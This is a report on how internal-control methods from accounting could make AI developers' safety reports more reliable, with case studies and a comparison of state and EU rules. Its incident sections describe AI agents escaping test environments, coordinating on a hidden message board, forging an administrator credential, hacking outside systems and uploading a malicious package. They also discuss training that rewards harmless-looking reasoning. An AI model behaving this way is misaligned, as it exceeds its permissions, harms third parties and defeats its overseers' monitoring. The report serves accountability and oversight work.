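# Internal control requirements for AI safety processes and the reliability of what developers report

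## What AI developers report, and what internal control is

Internal control is the system of rules, checks and records an organisation uses to make reasonably sure that its reports are right and its staff follow the law. The idea comes from accounting, and US law has required listed companies to apply it to their financial statements for more than two decades. Federal agencies follow their own version, *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government*, which the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, revised in May 2025.

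Lawmakers could extend the same duty to the companies that build the most capable AI systems. These companies tell regulators and the public how they tested their models, which dangers they found and what went wrong, but outsiders can rarely check these claims. Whether a duty to keep internal controls would make the claims more reliable depends first on what the companies report and what internal control can reasonably do.

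### Four kinds of report

The law already requires frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, to make some reports. Most such US laws apply to models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. One of them is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, which puts its heaviest duties on "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenues above $500 million. SB 53 names four documents.

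| Report | What it contains | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | How a large developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk, from the thresholds it uses to the way it secures its models and responds to incidents | The public, on the developer's website |
| Transparency report | Basic facts about a new model and, from large developers, summaries of the risk assessments, their results and the part that outside evaluators played | The public, on the website, no later than the model's release |
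| Critical safety incident report | The date, a short description, why the event qualifies, and whether it arose from the developer's internal use of the model | California's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
| Summary of risk from internal use | A large developer's assessments of catastrophic risk from models that it uses internally | The Office of Emergency Services, in confidence, every three months or on another reasonable schedule |

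Developers were already publishing long documents called system cards or model cards with new models, and a card that includes the required information counts as a transparency report.

The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The definition includes only harm that the model contributes to by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

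The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow too. Three of its four categories require that someone has already been harmed: tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that make up the model) that results in death or injury, loss of control with the same result, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk. This definition can miss serious events. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the act did not cover a hacking episode involving OpenAI. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, had already proposed that developers also report near misses, meaning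 harms that could have happened but did not.

### Why outsiders cannot easily check them

Readers of a transparency report see summaries, while the developer keeps the test scripts, logs and unused results. Kolt and colleagues describe an "inherent information deficit between industry and government" and contrast it with aviation, where regulators may conduct sweeping inspections of new aircraft technology.

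SB 53's public disclosure requirements narrow this gap only a little. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks. Transparency reports on two similar models may therefore rest on very different amounts of work, and readers have no common standard for comparing them. Developers may also make redactions needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, provided that they describe and explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years. Amendments removed risk assessments of internally used models from public disclosure altogether, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

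The state knows more than the public does, but it too receives summaries and short statements. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes California's design as one that trusts companies, which hold much of the expertise, to manage risks and disclose their evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. It credits SB 53 with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, is more critical and calls mere transparency insufficient. The two positions overlap, since *Trust but Verify* also calls for California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment. Under either approach, even an inspector with full legal powers could not check a developer's claims if the developer never kept the logs or cannot establish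 which version of a model it tested.

### How a safety claim comes about

In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims that its makers did not intend) as "low rather than very low". It attributes this rating to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, and refers readers to a longer Risk Report of August 2026.

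A reader sees such a claim before the evidence for it. The contents list of another Anthropic system card puts the risk assessment process and the conclusions ahead of the pages on what staff measured. Staff work in the opposite order, from measurements to conclusions, and a rating like this one is a judgement that may draw on many tests. A hypothetical example of a test that could support such a rating shows where errors can enter.

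Suppose a developer gives its model a hacking exercise in a closed test environment and wants to know how often the model uses login credentials that it comes across but has been told not to use. Staff write 100 scenarios and run each ten times, for a total of 1,000 runs. They can make mistakes as early as the design stage. The scenarios may be too artificial to show much about how the model would behave in a customer's network, or the time limit may be too short for the model to reach the credentials.

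The runs come next, along with the raw logs, which are machine records of every instruction, command and output. A technician may load last week's version of the model, the logging software may cut off long sessions, or some runs, say sixty, may crash.

At the analysis stage, graders read the other 940 logs and find 18 violations, a rate of 1.9 per cent. That rate is fair if the crashes were unrelated to the model's conduct. If the runs crashed because the model was interfering with the test environment, each of the 60 crashed runs might also be a violation, and the rate could be as high as 78 in 1,000, or 7.8 per cent. The logs are compatible with both rates, and the company's choice between them depends on whether anybody looked into the crashes.

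An engineer now summarises the analysis on one page for the people who decide on release. A natural summary is "about 2 per cent, similar to the previous model", which leaves out the crashes. The executive who signs off sees only that page, perhaps a day before launch and before a batch of repeat runs has finished. Finally, somebody editing the system card changes "about 2 per cent in our scenarios" to "the model rarely uses unauthorised credentials". If engineers retrained the model in the meantime, the published sentence describes a model that nobody tested. All of this can happen without anyone acting dishonestly.

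### Reliability, and the separate matter of validity

A reliable report is accurate, complete, timely and traceable. It is accurate if its statements match what happened, and complete if it leaves out nothing that would change a reader's view, such as the sixty crashes. It is timely if it arrives while the reader can still act on it, and traceable if someone can follow each statement back to the records behind it. A report can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, a figure of 1.9 per cent is accurate for the 940 graded runs but incomplete without the crashes.

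A test is valid if it measures what its designers say it measures, which is a separate question from whether its results are recorded and reported accurately. If the model behaves well only because the scenarios look like a puzzle, the developer can record every run perfectly and still learn almost nothing about how the model behaves in a real network. The results of a valid test can also be reported inaccurately.

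"Validity" has its scientific sense here, but it can mean something else in the accounting literature. COSO, the US body whose framework most of this vocabulary comes from, uses the word in its guidance on checks to mean that a recorded transaction really took place and followed the prescribed procedures. In that sense, the invented test is valid as long as someone really ran it with permission.

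### The definition and its five components

*Internal Control—Integrated Framework*, from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), defines internal control as "a process, effected by an entity's board of directors, management, and other personnel". The process is "designed to provide reasonable assurance" that the organisation will achieve its objectives in operations, reporting and compliance.

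Several words in this definition matter for AI. "Process" means that a policy document is not enough; COSO stresses the actions people take at every level. "Reporting" expressly includes non-financial reporting, so the framework covers system cards. COSO refers to "reasonable assurance" because even an effective system sometimes fails when people make mistakes or collude, or when managers set rules aside. COSO also separates what an organisation can control from what it can't. An airline cannot guarantee on-time departures in a hurricane season, so its controls can at most keep management informed, in time, of how far the airline is from that goal. Similarly, an AI developer can reasonably promise to report its tests honestly, but it cannot reasonably promise that a model will never do harm.

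COSO divides the system into five components and attaches seventeen principles to them. The control environment consists of the standards, structures and tone that the board and senior management set. It is weak if the board never asks about test results. Risk assessment means working out what could keep the organisation from its objectives, including fraud and change. For safety reporting, that would include a new grading tool or a bonus that depends on the launch date. Control activities are the concrete checks. Information and communication covers how the information people need flows within the company and to outsiders. This component includes disclosure controls, the procedures that bring information to the people who decide on disclosure in time for them to use it. These controls ensure, for example, that whoever drafts the system card hears about the crashes before publication.

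The last component, monitoring activities, involves checking whether the other four exist and work, and reporting any flaws to people who can fix them. In many large organisations, an internal audit unit that reports to the board does part of this work. Schuett (2023) argued in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that AI companies should set up such a unit, but warned that senior management can capture it.

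### How the checks work

Control activities are either preventive or detective, and COSO says the main difference is timing. A preventive control stops an error just before it occurs. In the credentials test, this could be software that blocks a run from starting unless the loaded model matches the version on the test plan. A detective control finds an error after it occurs but before the process ends. For a safety report, the process ends at publication, so a reviewer who recalculates the rate from the logs has to do it before the card is published. Either type works only if somebody acts on what it finds.

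COSO also notes that controls differ in precision. A purchasing manager who reviews every order above a million dollars catches only large errors, while software that compares every order with the price list covers orders of any size. An executive who reads one page before a launch, like the purchasing manager, catches only large errors.

Separation of duties (COSO's term is "segregation") means dividing a task so that no one person can make an error or commit fraud and also conceal it. In COSO's example, a manager who authorises credit sales should not also keep the customer accounts, because they could then invent a sale. In the credentials test, the product manager who wants the model out by Friday should not decide which runs to exclude. Separation lowers the risk but doesn't remove it, because two people can still collude. If a team is too small to divide the work, COSO suggests a substitute,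 such as regular review by someone outside the team.

A reconciliation compares two records that should agree and explains any difference. Suppose the scheduling system shows that 1,000 runs started, but the results file has only 940 rows. Someone has to account for the other 60 runs before anyone calculates a percentage. In a related example from COSO, checking each customer's address on sales orders helps with accuracy but not completeness. For completeness, a company needs to number the orders and check that it has processed every one. Developers can number test runs in the same way.

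An audit trail is the records that let a later reader reconstruct who did what, when and with which version. The closest accounting requirement is in *AS 2201* (2007), the US standard for audits of internal control issued by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). It calls for companies to keep records that reflect their transactions accurately and "in reasonable detail". With a good audit trail, someone checking the "1.9 per cent" figure six months later can find the model version, the scenarios, the graders' instructions, and who left out the crashed runs and why.

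The same standard defines a material weakness. A deficiency exists when a control is missing, badly designed or badly operated. It becomes a material weakness when it leaves a reasonable possibility that an important error will be neither prevented nor caught. If nobody at the developer ever compares the runs that started with the runs in the results file, and anyone on the team can delete rows, that is a material weakness even in a month when no one deletes any. The word "material" is hard to apply to AI. Accountants judge importance by what would matter to an investor, and they have long practice in doing so. SB 53 forbids "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, but its list of definitions does not include the term. The difference between 1.9 per cent and 7.8 per cent would presumably be material if it took the model past a threshold in the developer's own framework,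 but otherwise it is open to argument.

Management override happens when senior people set aside a control that binds everyone else. COSO reserves the term for illegitimate purposes, such as personal gain or making the organisation's performance or compliance look better than it is. A chief executive who tells the analyst to drop ten of the eighteen violations, so that the rate falls below a threshold, is overriding a control. COSO distinguishes this from management intervention, a legitimate departure from the rules in a case they were not designed for. The head of safety would be intervening if, after a data centre failed, they accepted 900 runs instead of the planned 1,000, wrote down the reason and told the reviewers. Interventions are generally open and documented, while people who override controls usually leave no record.

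### Internal control and its neighbours

Several other activities involve the same models, and people can easily credit internal control with what those activities achieve or blame it when they fail.

Internal controls are most likely to be confused with safeguards on the model, because AI researchers also use "control" to mean keeping a model from doing harm. A filter that blocks requests for weapons instructions acts on the model's inputs and outputs. An internal control acts on people and records, for example by requiring someone to confirm that the filter in the released product is the one that staff tested. The two overlap in places. Logging, for example, helps to contain a misbehaving model and also produces the records on which an incident report depends. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sorts what an auditor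 might examine into a model level (dangerous capabilities, whether evaluations reflect real behaviour), a system level (access, logging, incident response) and a governance level (board oversight, release decisions, escalation).

Risk management means deciding which dangers matter and what to do about them. According to COSO, control activities help ensure that people carry out the chosen response, and an organisation that accepts a risk typically needs none for that risk. A developer could therefore accept a risk that most people would find reckless, say so plainly in its framework, and still have excellent controls over its reporting. Risk management and internal control overlap somewhat, because COSO counts risk assessment as a component of internal control. But a system of controls over safety reports addresses risks to the report's reliability, not the risks to the world that the framework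 covers.

Capability evaluation produces evidence of what a model can do or tends to do, and internal control determines whether that evidence reaches the reader complete and unaltered.

The PCAOB standard also explicitly excludes the outside auditor's procedures from a company's internal control. This makes sense because a company that relies on its auditor to catch mistakes has no check of its own. An auditor can give an attestation, which is a signed opinion on a company's statement or on its controls, and that opinion is worth more when there are controls to test. By December 2025, outside work on AI mostly did not include such attestations. Gomez and colleagues found that developers were commissioning evaluations of particular capabilities and safeguards from METR, Apollo Research, Irregular and others, but found little evidence that anyone was giving assurance on organisational controls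 or on compliance with the frameworks.

### Three hard cases

A reliable report can describe a test that has little validity. For example, a developer might give its model ten minutes and no tools for a task on which experts spend a day with good equipment, then publish the model's failing score and the test conditions. Internal control over reporting has worked in this case, and a reader who knows the field can see how little the score means. But if the developer writes that the model "cannot" do the task, the report is no longer accurate, even though every figure is correct, because the test can't support that claim. A reviewer could catch this by comparing each published sentence with the limits of the test behind it. The developer might also require a qualified person to approve every test design before the runs begin. This control ensures that a review takes place, but the quality of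 the review depends on the state of the science. COSO lists unsuitable objectives and faulty human judgement among the limitations of any internal control system.

A published figure can be right by luck, even though nobody reconciled the runs or checked the model version. The PCAOB addresses this case directly. A material weakness may exist even when the accounts contain no material misstatement, and an auditor may not infer from the absence of errors that a control works. *Reassessing Sarbanes-Oxley* (Cunningham, 2025), congressional testimony that criticises the US rules on financial controls, also notes that a company can have weak controls and clean financials. Under the definition given earlier, the lucky report probably also fails on traceability, because nobody can show why it is right.

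A year of reports without a serious error is weak evidence that a developer has internal controls. Suppose a developer without controls has a one-in-five chance of a serious error in each report. If errors occur independently, it has a 41 per cent chance of publishing four quarterly reports without one (0.8 to the fourth power). A second developer that makes as many errors but catches nine in ten before publication has a one-in-fifty chance of a serious error in each report, and a 92 per cent chance of a year without one. Such a year is therefore only a little more than twice as likely with the controls as without them, and it is even weaker evidence of controls where outsiders would not notice the errors.

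The last case is a false report that a chief executive forces through good controls. COSO concedes that if management can override controls, "the entire system may fail", and Cunningham points out that strong controls can coexist with misstatements. Sometimes the controls were effective and the false report is the kind of failure that reasonable assurance allows for. But under the PCAOB standard, a company's controls include those over management override and measures that reduce the pressure on managers to falsify results, so the ease of the override is itself evidence about the system. Suppose the chief executive had to pressure three people, one of them used the anonymous internal channel that SB 53 obliges large developers to offer, and the board knew within two weeks. That company's controls worked, though late. If the chief executive could open the results file, change a number and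 leave no trace, the company had a material weakness all along, however good its other checks were.

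## Reports that were wrong, late or missing

The known reporting failures range from one miscounted survey answer to a company's admission that it gave a federal agency a false record. They fall roughly into five groups: clerical and process errors, omissions, late reports, disputed interpretations and deliberate deception. Some cases could belong to more than one group, because outsiders rarely know what a company's staff knew at the time. Internal controls work much better for some of these failures than for others. For example, reconciling the records will catch the miscounted survey answer, but it won't settle a dispute over what a promise meant.

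### Clerical and process errors

In a February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that its models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the argument with access to some non-public material. According to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, most of the company's autonomy tests were no longer informative because the models scored too well on them, so the rating depended mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR found that Anthropic's summary counted one missing answer, about 6 per cent of the sample, as a negative one.

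Comparing the answers received with those in the summary would have revealed the mistake in minutes. METR's more serious criticism was that the survey provided little evidence even with the right count, because of its size, framing and coarse answer options. METR also thought the argument overlooked the chance that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. Reconciling the answers would not fix these problems, which concern validity. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based that judgment on later evidence, including its own evaluations. It expected Anthropic to revise the published text.

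Other errors became known because the developer corrected them publicly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, dated 9 June, called alignment risk "low" in its executive summary but "very low" in the detailed chapter. Anthropic corrected the summary on 25 June. The same day, it admitted that the card had described a change in grading that the published scores did not yet reflect. The first error made the model look riskier than the company believed it was, so it was probably careless. A reviewer could have caught it by checking each sentence of the summary against the relevant chapter. Catching the second would have required an audit trail linking every score to the version of the grader that produced it.

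Developers sometimes misstate their own commitments too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 originally described one of the company's commitments as covering "all future models" above a certain level of capability. The commitment covered only "all future frontier models" above that level, and Anthropic restored the missing word within days. Such errors matter more now that SB 53 makes developers' published frameworks binding.

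The most consequential process error concerned training. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and safety staff read it for signs of bad intent. If training rewards reasoning that looks harmless, a model may learn to write harmless-looking reasoning whatever it goes on to do, which makes that reasoning less useful as evidence. Anthropic's policy was to avoid such training, except for some data based on older models' transcripts.

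In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had exposed models' chains of thought to the code that scores their attempts during reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The error affected about 8 per cent of the reinforcement-learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, in computer use, office work and a small set of science and engineering tasks. It also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, which the company had already released. Anthropic said it did not know how much the error had changed the way Mythos Preview reasons.

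The system card for Opus 4.6 had mentioned only a separate and far smaller exposure, which affected under 0.01 per cent of samples according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. Outside review did not reveal the larger one either. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) drew on an unredacted version of Anthropic's February report on Opus 4.6 and found the evidence "generally clearly represented", but a reviewer who checks a report against the company's documents cannot find a bug that nobody has noticed.

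Redwood, an AI safety research group, argues that someone reading 100 random samples of the reward code's input would probably have caught the larger fault. If 8 per cent of samples are faulty, the chance that 100 random samples include at least one faulty one is 1 − 0.92^100, or 99.98 per cent. For a fault in 0.01 per cent of samples, the chance is about 1 per cent. The reader would also need to know to look for exposed reasoning, and Redwood suspects that nobody was clearly responsible for this.

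A rarer fault needs an automated check. Redwood suggests changing only the chain of thought in a transcript and seeing whether the score changes. It estimates that noticing the larger fault in the earlier models would take a few hours' work, and that building a fairly reliable process would take a couple of person-weeks. These are an outsider's guesses, and Redwood calls its reconstruction speculation. It also points out that Anthropic's case for safety did not rely heavily on chains of thought, so the company may have protected the more central parts more carefully.

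### Omissions

Anthropic's February report also left out the platforms on which contractors rate and test its models. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that stop the models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not cover these platforms, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which cites the company's August 2026 Risk Report. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated some 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of the vendors lacked screening that could stop even a less sophisticated attacker.

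Anthropic disclosed the gap itself. It wrote that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and it revised its assessment of the risk in February from very low to low. The company then used another of its models to check every message people had sent through the platforms. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards, and 62 came from neither. Staff read the 62, plus 30 of the test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, but that "other, similar issues unknown to us" had become more likely.

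One setting, meant only for internal use, had switched off both the filters and the logging of flagged traffic, so any control that relied on the log would have found nothing wrong. A check that didn't rely on the log would have worked, such as comparing the number of exchanges on each platform with the number that passed through the filters. So would a list of every route to the models, with a named person confirming which safeguards run on each. Those preparing the February report could then have seen that a route was missing.

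Anthropic blacked out an entire incident in its August report. Readers can at least see that redaction and ask about it, which they couldn't do with the contractor platforms. Before publishing the report, Anthropic gave its model Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything. In its review, the model wrote that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports", and that the redacted incident was informative and could have been described more abstractly instead. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published the review with the report, but left the problems largely as they were.

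It is harder to show that a report omitted something when no rule lists what it must contain. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither SB 53 nor the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI specifies which facts about internally used models a developer must disclose. A company can comply and still leave out most of what an outsider would want to know.

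### Late reports

Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later, on 16 April. Outsiders could easily spot the gap because they only had to check whether a card had been published. Google told the news site TechCrunch that it considered the March version experimental and would publish documentation when the model became generally available. The first card was short and contained little about tests for dangerous capabilities.

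The obvious control is a release gate, which blocks public access until the model card is ready. But a gate works only if the company defines "release" sensibly. If the rule exempted anything labelled experimental, a gate working as designed would still have let Gemini 2.5 Pro through.

A company can also report an incident late because it was slow to detect it. In 2026 Anthropic's models gained unintended internet access during cybersecurity evaluations and broke into real systems. The earliest incident, in April, went undetected for roughly three months, according to a letter from the office of Rep. Casar, who had questioned the company. Anthropic started reviewing its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The commentator Zvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, counts 141,006 instances of unintended access, three of which involved hacking real websites.

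In the case that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed. The model had repeatedly written in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it wasn't. An alarm on any connection from a test machine to an outside address would have been a simple detective control. It could have gone off in April, and it would have required no judgement about the model's intentions.

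### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's failure prompted Anthropic to investigate. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to find the answers to a hacking test. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own models on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

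No law clearly required OpenAI to report the breach. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) doubted that the breach met every element of the definition of a critical safety incident shared by California, New York and Illinois. Mission Local reported that an official from California's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that it "did not meet the threshold". The public therefore depended on what OpenAI chose to disclose, and OpenAI's account changed as its investigation went on.

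In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described its findings as preliminary and blamed GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". A week later the company said the second model was an internal research prototype that it had never intended to release. It added that the agents had also got into four accounts on four other services.

The largest addition came on 26 August in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It dates the first sign of trouble to 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note for other agents on a server that supplied software packages. Agents began using the server as a message board, and on 26 May one used it to reach the internet. An internal team noticed both the messages and the internet access in late May. On 5 July, after the agents' traffic had crashed the server, security staff opened an incident, removed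 exposed credentials and later rebuilt the machine. Evaluations then resumed. OpenAI says that the message board and its significance "were not apparent to the leaders" handling the July incident. By 8 July the agents had rebuilt the board and regained internet access, and within days they were inside Hugging Face's systems.

Someone at the company therefore knew the relevant fact about six weeks before the people who needed it. A disclosure control that sent such observations to a central desk would have informed the July team of the May sighting. It is impossible to know whether the team would then have kept the evaluations switched off. OpenAI says it is still reviewing the processes involved. It has also asked California to toughen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

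Even a candid voluntary report can leave readers unable to tell what it omits. OpenAI let two outside investigators, METR and Redwood, examine only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, according to Mission Local. That period excludes the May sighting and the 19 July alert that led OpenAI to the breach. The investigators also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that another internal model, in a separate test run, found signing-key material left over from earlier agent activity and used it to create a new administrator credential. Reuters later linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which the company had not disclosed.

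### Disputed interpretations

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, the company's frontier AI framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the release broke California law, which OpenAI disputes (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The framework calls for safeguards against deception and sabotage by models with high cyber risk, and Midas found no sign that OpenAI had put them in place before the release.

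OpenAI answered that the safeguards apply only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It conceded the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said the model's system card had clarified it. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. Midas argued that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

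The facts are also in dispute. OpenAI says the model did not show long-range autonomy, but admits it has no definitive test for this and relies on proxies and expert judgement. Midas points out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

OpenAI published its reading of the rule with the model, so this was not concealment. But a company that interprets its own promise on launch day has a strong incentive to prefer the reading that lets the launch go ahead. A useful control would be for someone outside the product team to complete a checklist before the results arrive, matching each commitment in the framework to the evidence that the company has met it. This would expose ambiguous wording early enough for the company to amend the framework openly. It would also produce a dated record of who decided what, which a court could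 use. It could not determine whose reading was right or provide a better test of autonomy.

### Deliberate deception

The clearest proven case comes from self-driving cars. On 2 October 2023, a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco after another vehicle threw her into its path. The car stopped, failed to detect the woman underneath, and dragged her more than 20 feet as it tried to pull over. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, describes what the company told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator.

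The next morning, Cruise employees summarised the crash for NHTSA in a video call and did not mention the dragging. They tried to show a recording, but the part with the dragging did not play because of technical difficulties. That afternoon the company filed a written report that was supposed to cover events after the crash but also omitted the dragging. Cruise gave NHTSA the full video the same day, but did not correct that report or the follow-up due ten days after the accident.

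By January 2024 the Justice Department was investigating Cruise (Liedtke, 2024). That September Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and submit a plan to improve its compliance (Chapman, 2024). In November it admitted to providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation. Prosecutors agreed to defer the case for three years in return for a $500,000 fine, a safety compliance programme and annual progress reports.

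Cruise's own law firm had reached a milder view in January, finding that the evidence did not show an intention to mislead regulators. The right control depends on which account is correct. If staff assumed that the video would show regulators what had happened, a second person who compared the written report with the recording would have fixed the problem within the hour. If staff wanted the dragging left out, a reviewer would have helped only by reporting to someone else and having the power to stop the filing. On either account, a rule that staff must correct any filing they learn is incomplete would have applied to the follow-up report, which gave them a second opportunity to disclose the dragging.

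Helen Toner's allegations against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, are much less settled. Toner sat on the board that briefly removed Altman in November 2023. In an interview on *The TED AI Show* in May 2024, she said that on multiple occasions Altman had given the board "inaccurate information about the small number of formal safety processes" at the company, so the board could not judge how well those processes worked. The journalist Keach Hagey later reported an example in which Altman told the board that a joint safety panel with Microsoft had approved three additions to GPT-4, but Toner asked for the paperwork and found approval for only one.

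Bret Taylor, who chaired the new board, replied that an outside law firm had reviewed the events and concluded that the old board had not acted out of concern about product safety or security. That conclusion concerns why the directors removed Altman and leaves open whether what he told them was accurate. Nobody has proved that he meant to mislead them, and an executive can misstate a committee's decisions through haste. Either way, Toner's request for the paperwork was a way to reconcile his account with the records, and it worked because she thought to make it. If safety staff or an internal audit unit had sent approval records directly to the board, she would not have needed to ask.

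### Scores for transparency and adherence

Individual cases cannot show how common such failures are, so researchers have also scored companies systematically. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by a Stanford-led team of academics, grades developers on how much they publish about their models. The average score in the December 2025 edition was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM received 95, while xAI and Midjourney received 14 each. The fall in the average partly reflects changes the researchers made to the indicators and the set of companies.

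A second group, led by Jennifer Wang, assessed in 2025 whether 16 companies were keeping their voluntary promises to the White House. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was just over 50 per cent. The average for securing model weights was only 17 per cent. Wang and colleagues could credit only what companies had disclosed, so a developer with strong security that disclosed little about it would score badly.

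Both projects measure how much companies disclose, but not whether the disclosures are accurate. Anthropic's February report would have earned credit for describing the company's safeguards even though the filters on its contractor platforms were off at the time. A developer could in principle raise its score by publishing more statements while checking each one less.

### What the sample leaves out

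Any such list omits errors that nobody has found, and the way the known ones were discovered suggests there are many. METR found the survey mistake because it had seen non-public material. Anthropic discovered its models' break-ins only after a competitor's announcement prompted a search, and the public learned of the German website from a news agency. The contractor gap went unnoticed for eleven months. Similar errors in reports from late 2026 may not surface until well into 2027.

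Official silence is equally weak evidence of compliance. At the hearing on the Hugging Face breach, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee responsible, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Her office's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) attributes much of what the public knows about the year's loss-of-control incidents to voluntary reporting.

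The list also makes developers look worse for being open about their errors. Anthropic appears in it more often than any other developer, in large part because it dates its corrections and publishes long risk reports describing its own mistakes. Redwood and Zvi both criticise the company sharply but give it credit for this. Suppose one developer makes twenty errors in a year and publishes corrections for ten, while another makes forty, of which outsiders discover two. A public tally would make the first look five times as careless, although it made half as many errors and caught far more of them. A legal duty to keep internal controls could at first have the same effect, because more people would be looking for errors and more corrections would be on record.

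## What laws and bills require

No AI law yet explicitly requires developers to maintain internal controls over their safety reports. Illinois comes closest, requiring an outside auditor to assess every large developer's internal controls from 2028. California, New York and the European Union impose duties on developers, such as following their own published frameworks or not misleading the public, that are hard to meet without internal controls.

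The three state laws are similar. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect in January 2027. The state rewrote it in March 2026 to match California's law more closely. Illinois's governor signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), from the law firm DWT, describes the three laws as "substantially harmonized" and, in effect, a national standard.

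The EU's AI Act is binding, and developers of general-purpose models can sign a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the developers bound by the code's safety chapter. Meta declined to sign the code and must show compliance another way.

| Element | California | New York | Illinois | EU code and AI Act |
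|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit January 2028 | Code August 2025; enforcement August 2026 |
| Governance duty | Describe and follow internal governance practices | The same, described "in detail" | As in California | Assign responsibility for overseeing, managing and checking risk work |
| Test records | No specific duty | No specific duty | No specific duty, but the auditor may see what it reasonably needs | Describe evaluations and results for the regulator |
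| Retention | Redacted text, five years | Redacted text, five years | Redacted text, five years; full audit report, deployment plus five years | Incident records, at least five years |
| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Officer responsibility | No officer certifies | No officer certifies | No officer certifies; the auditor looks at the powers of senior staff | Senior bodies hold assigned duties; no officer certifies |
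| Audit | None | None | Yearly, by an independent third party | Outside evaluators test most new models; other outside assurance "as appropriate" |
| Assessment of controls | None | None | By the auditor | Company reviews its own framework and adherence |
| False statements | Ban, with good-faith exception | Ban, with good-faith exception | Ban, with good-faith exception | Fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to the regulator |
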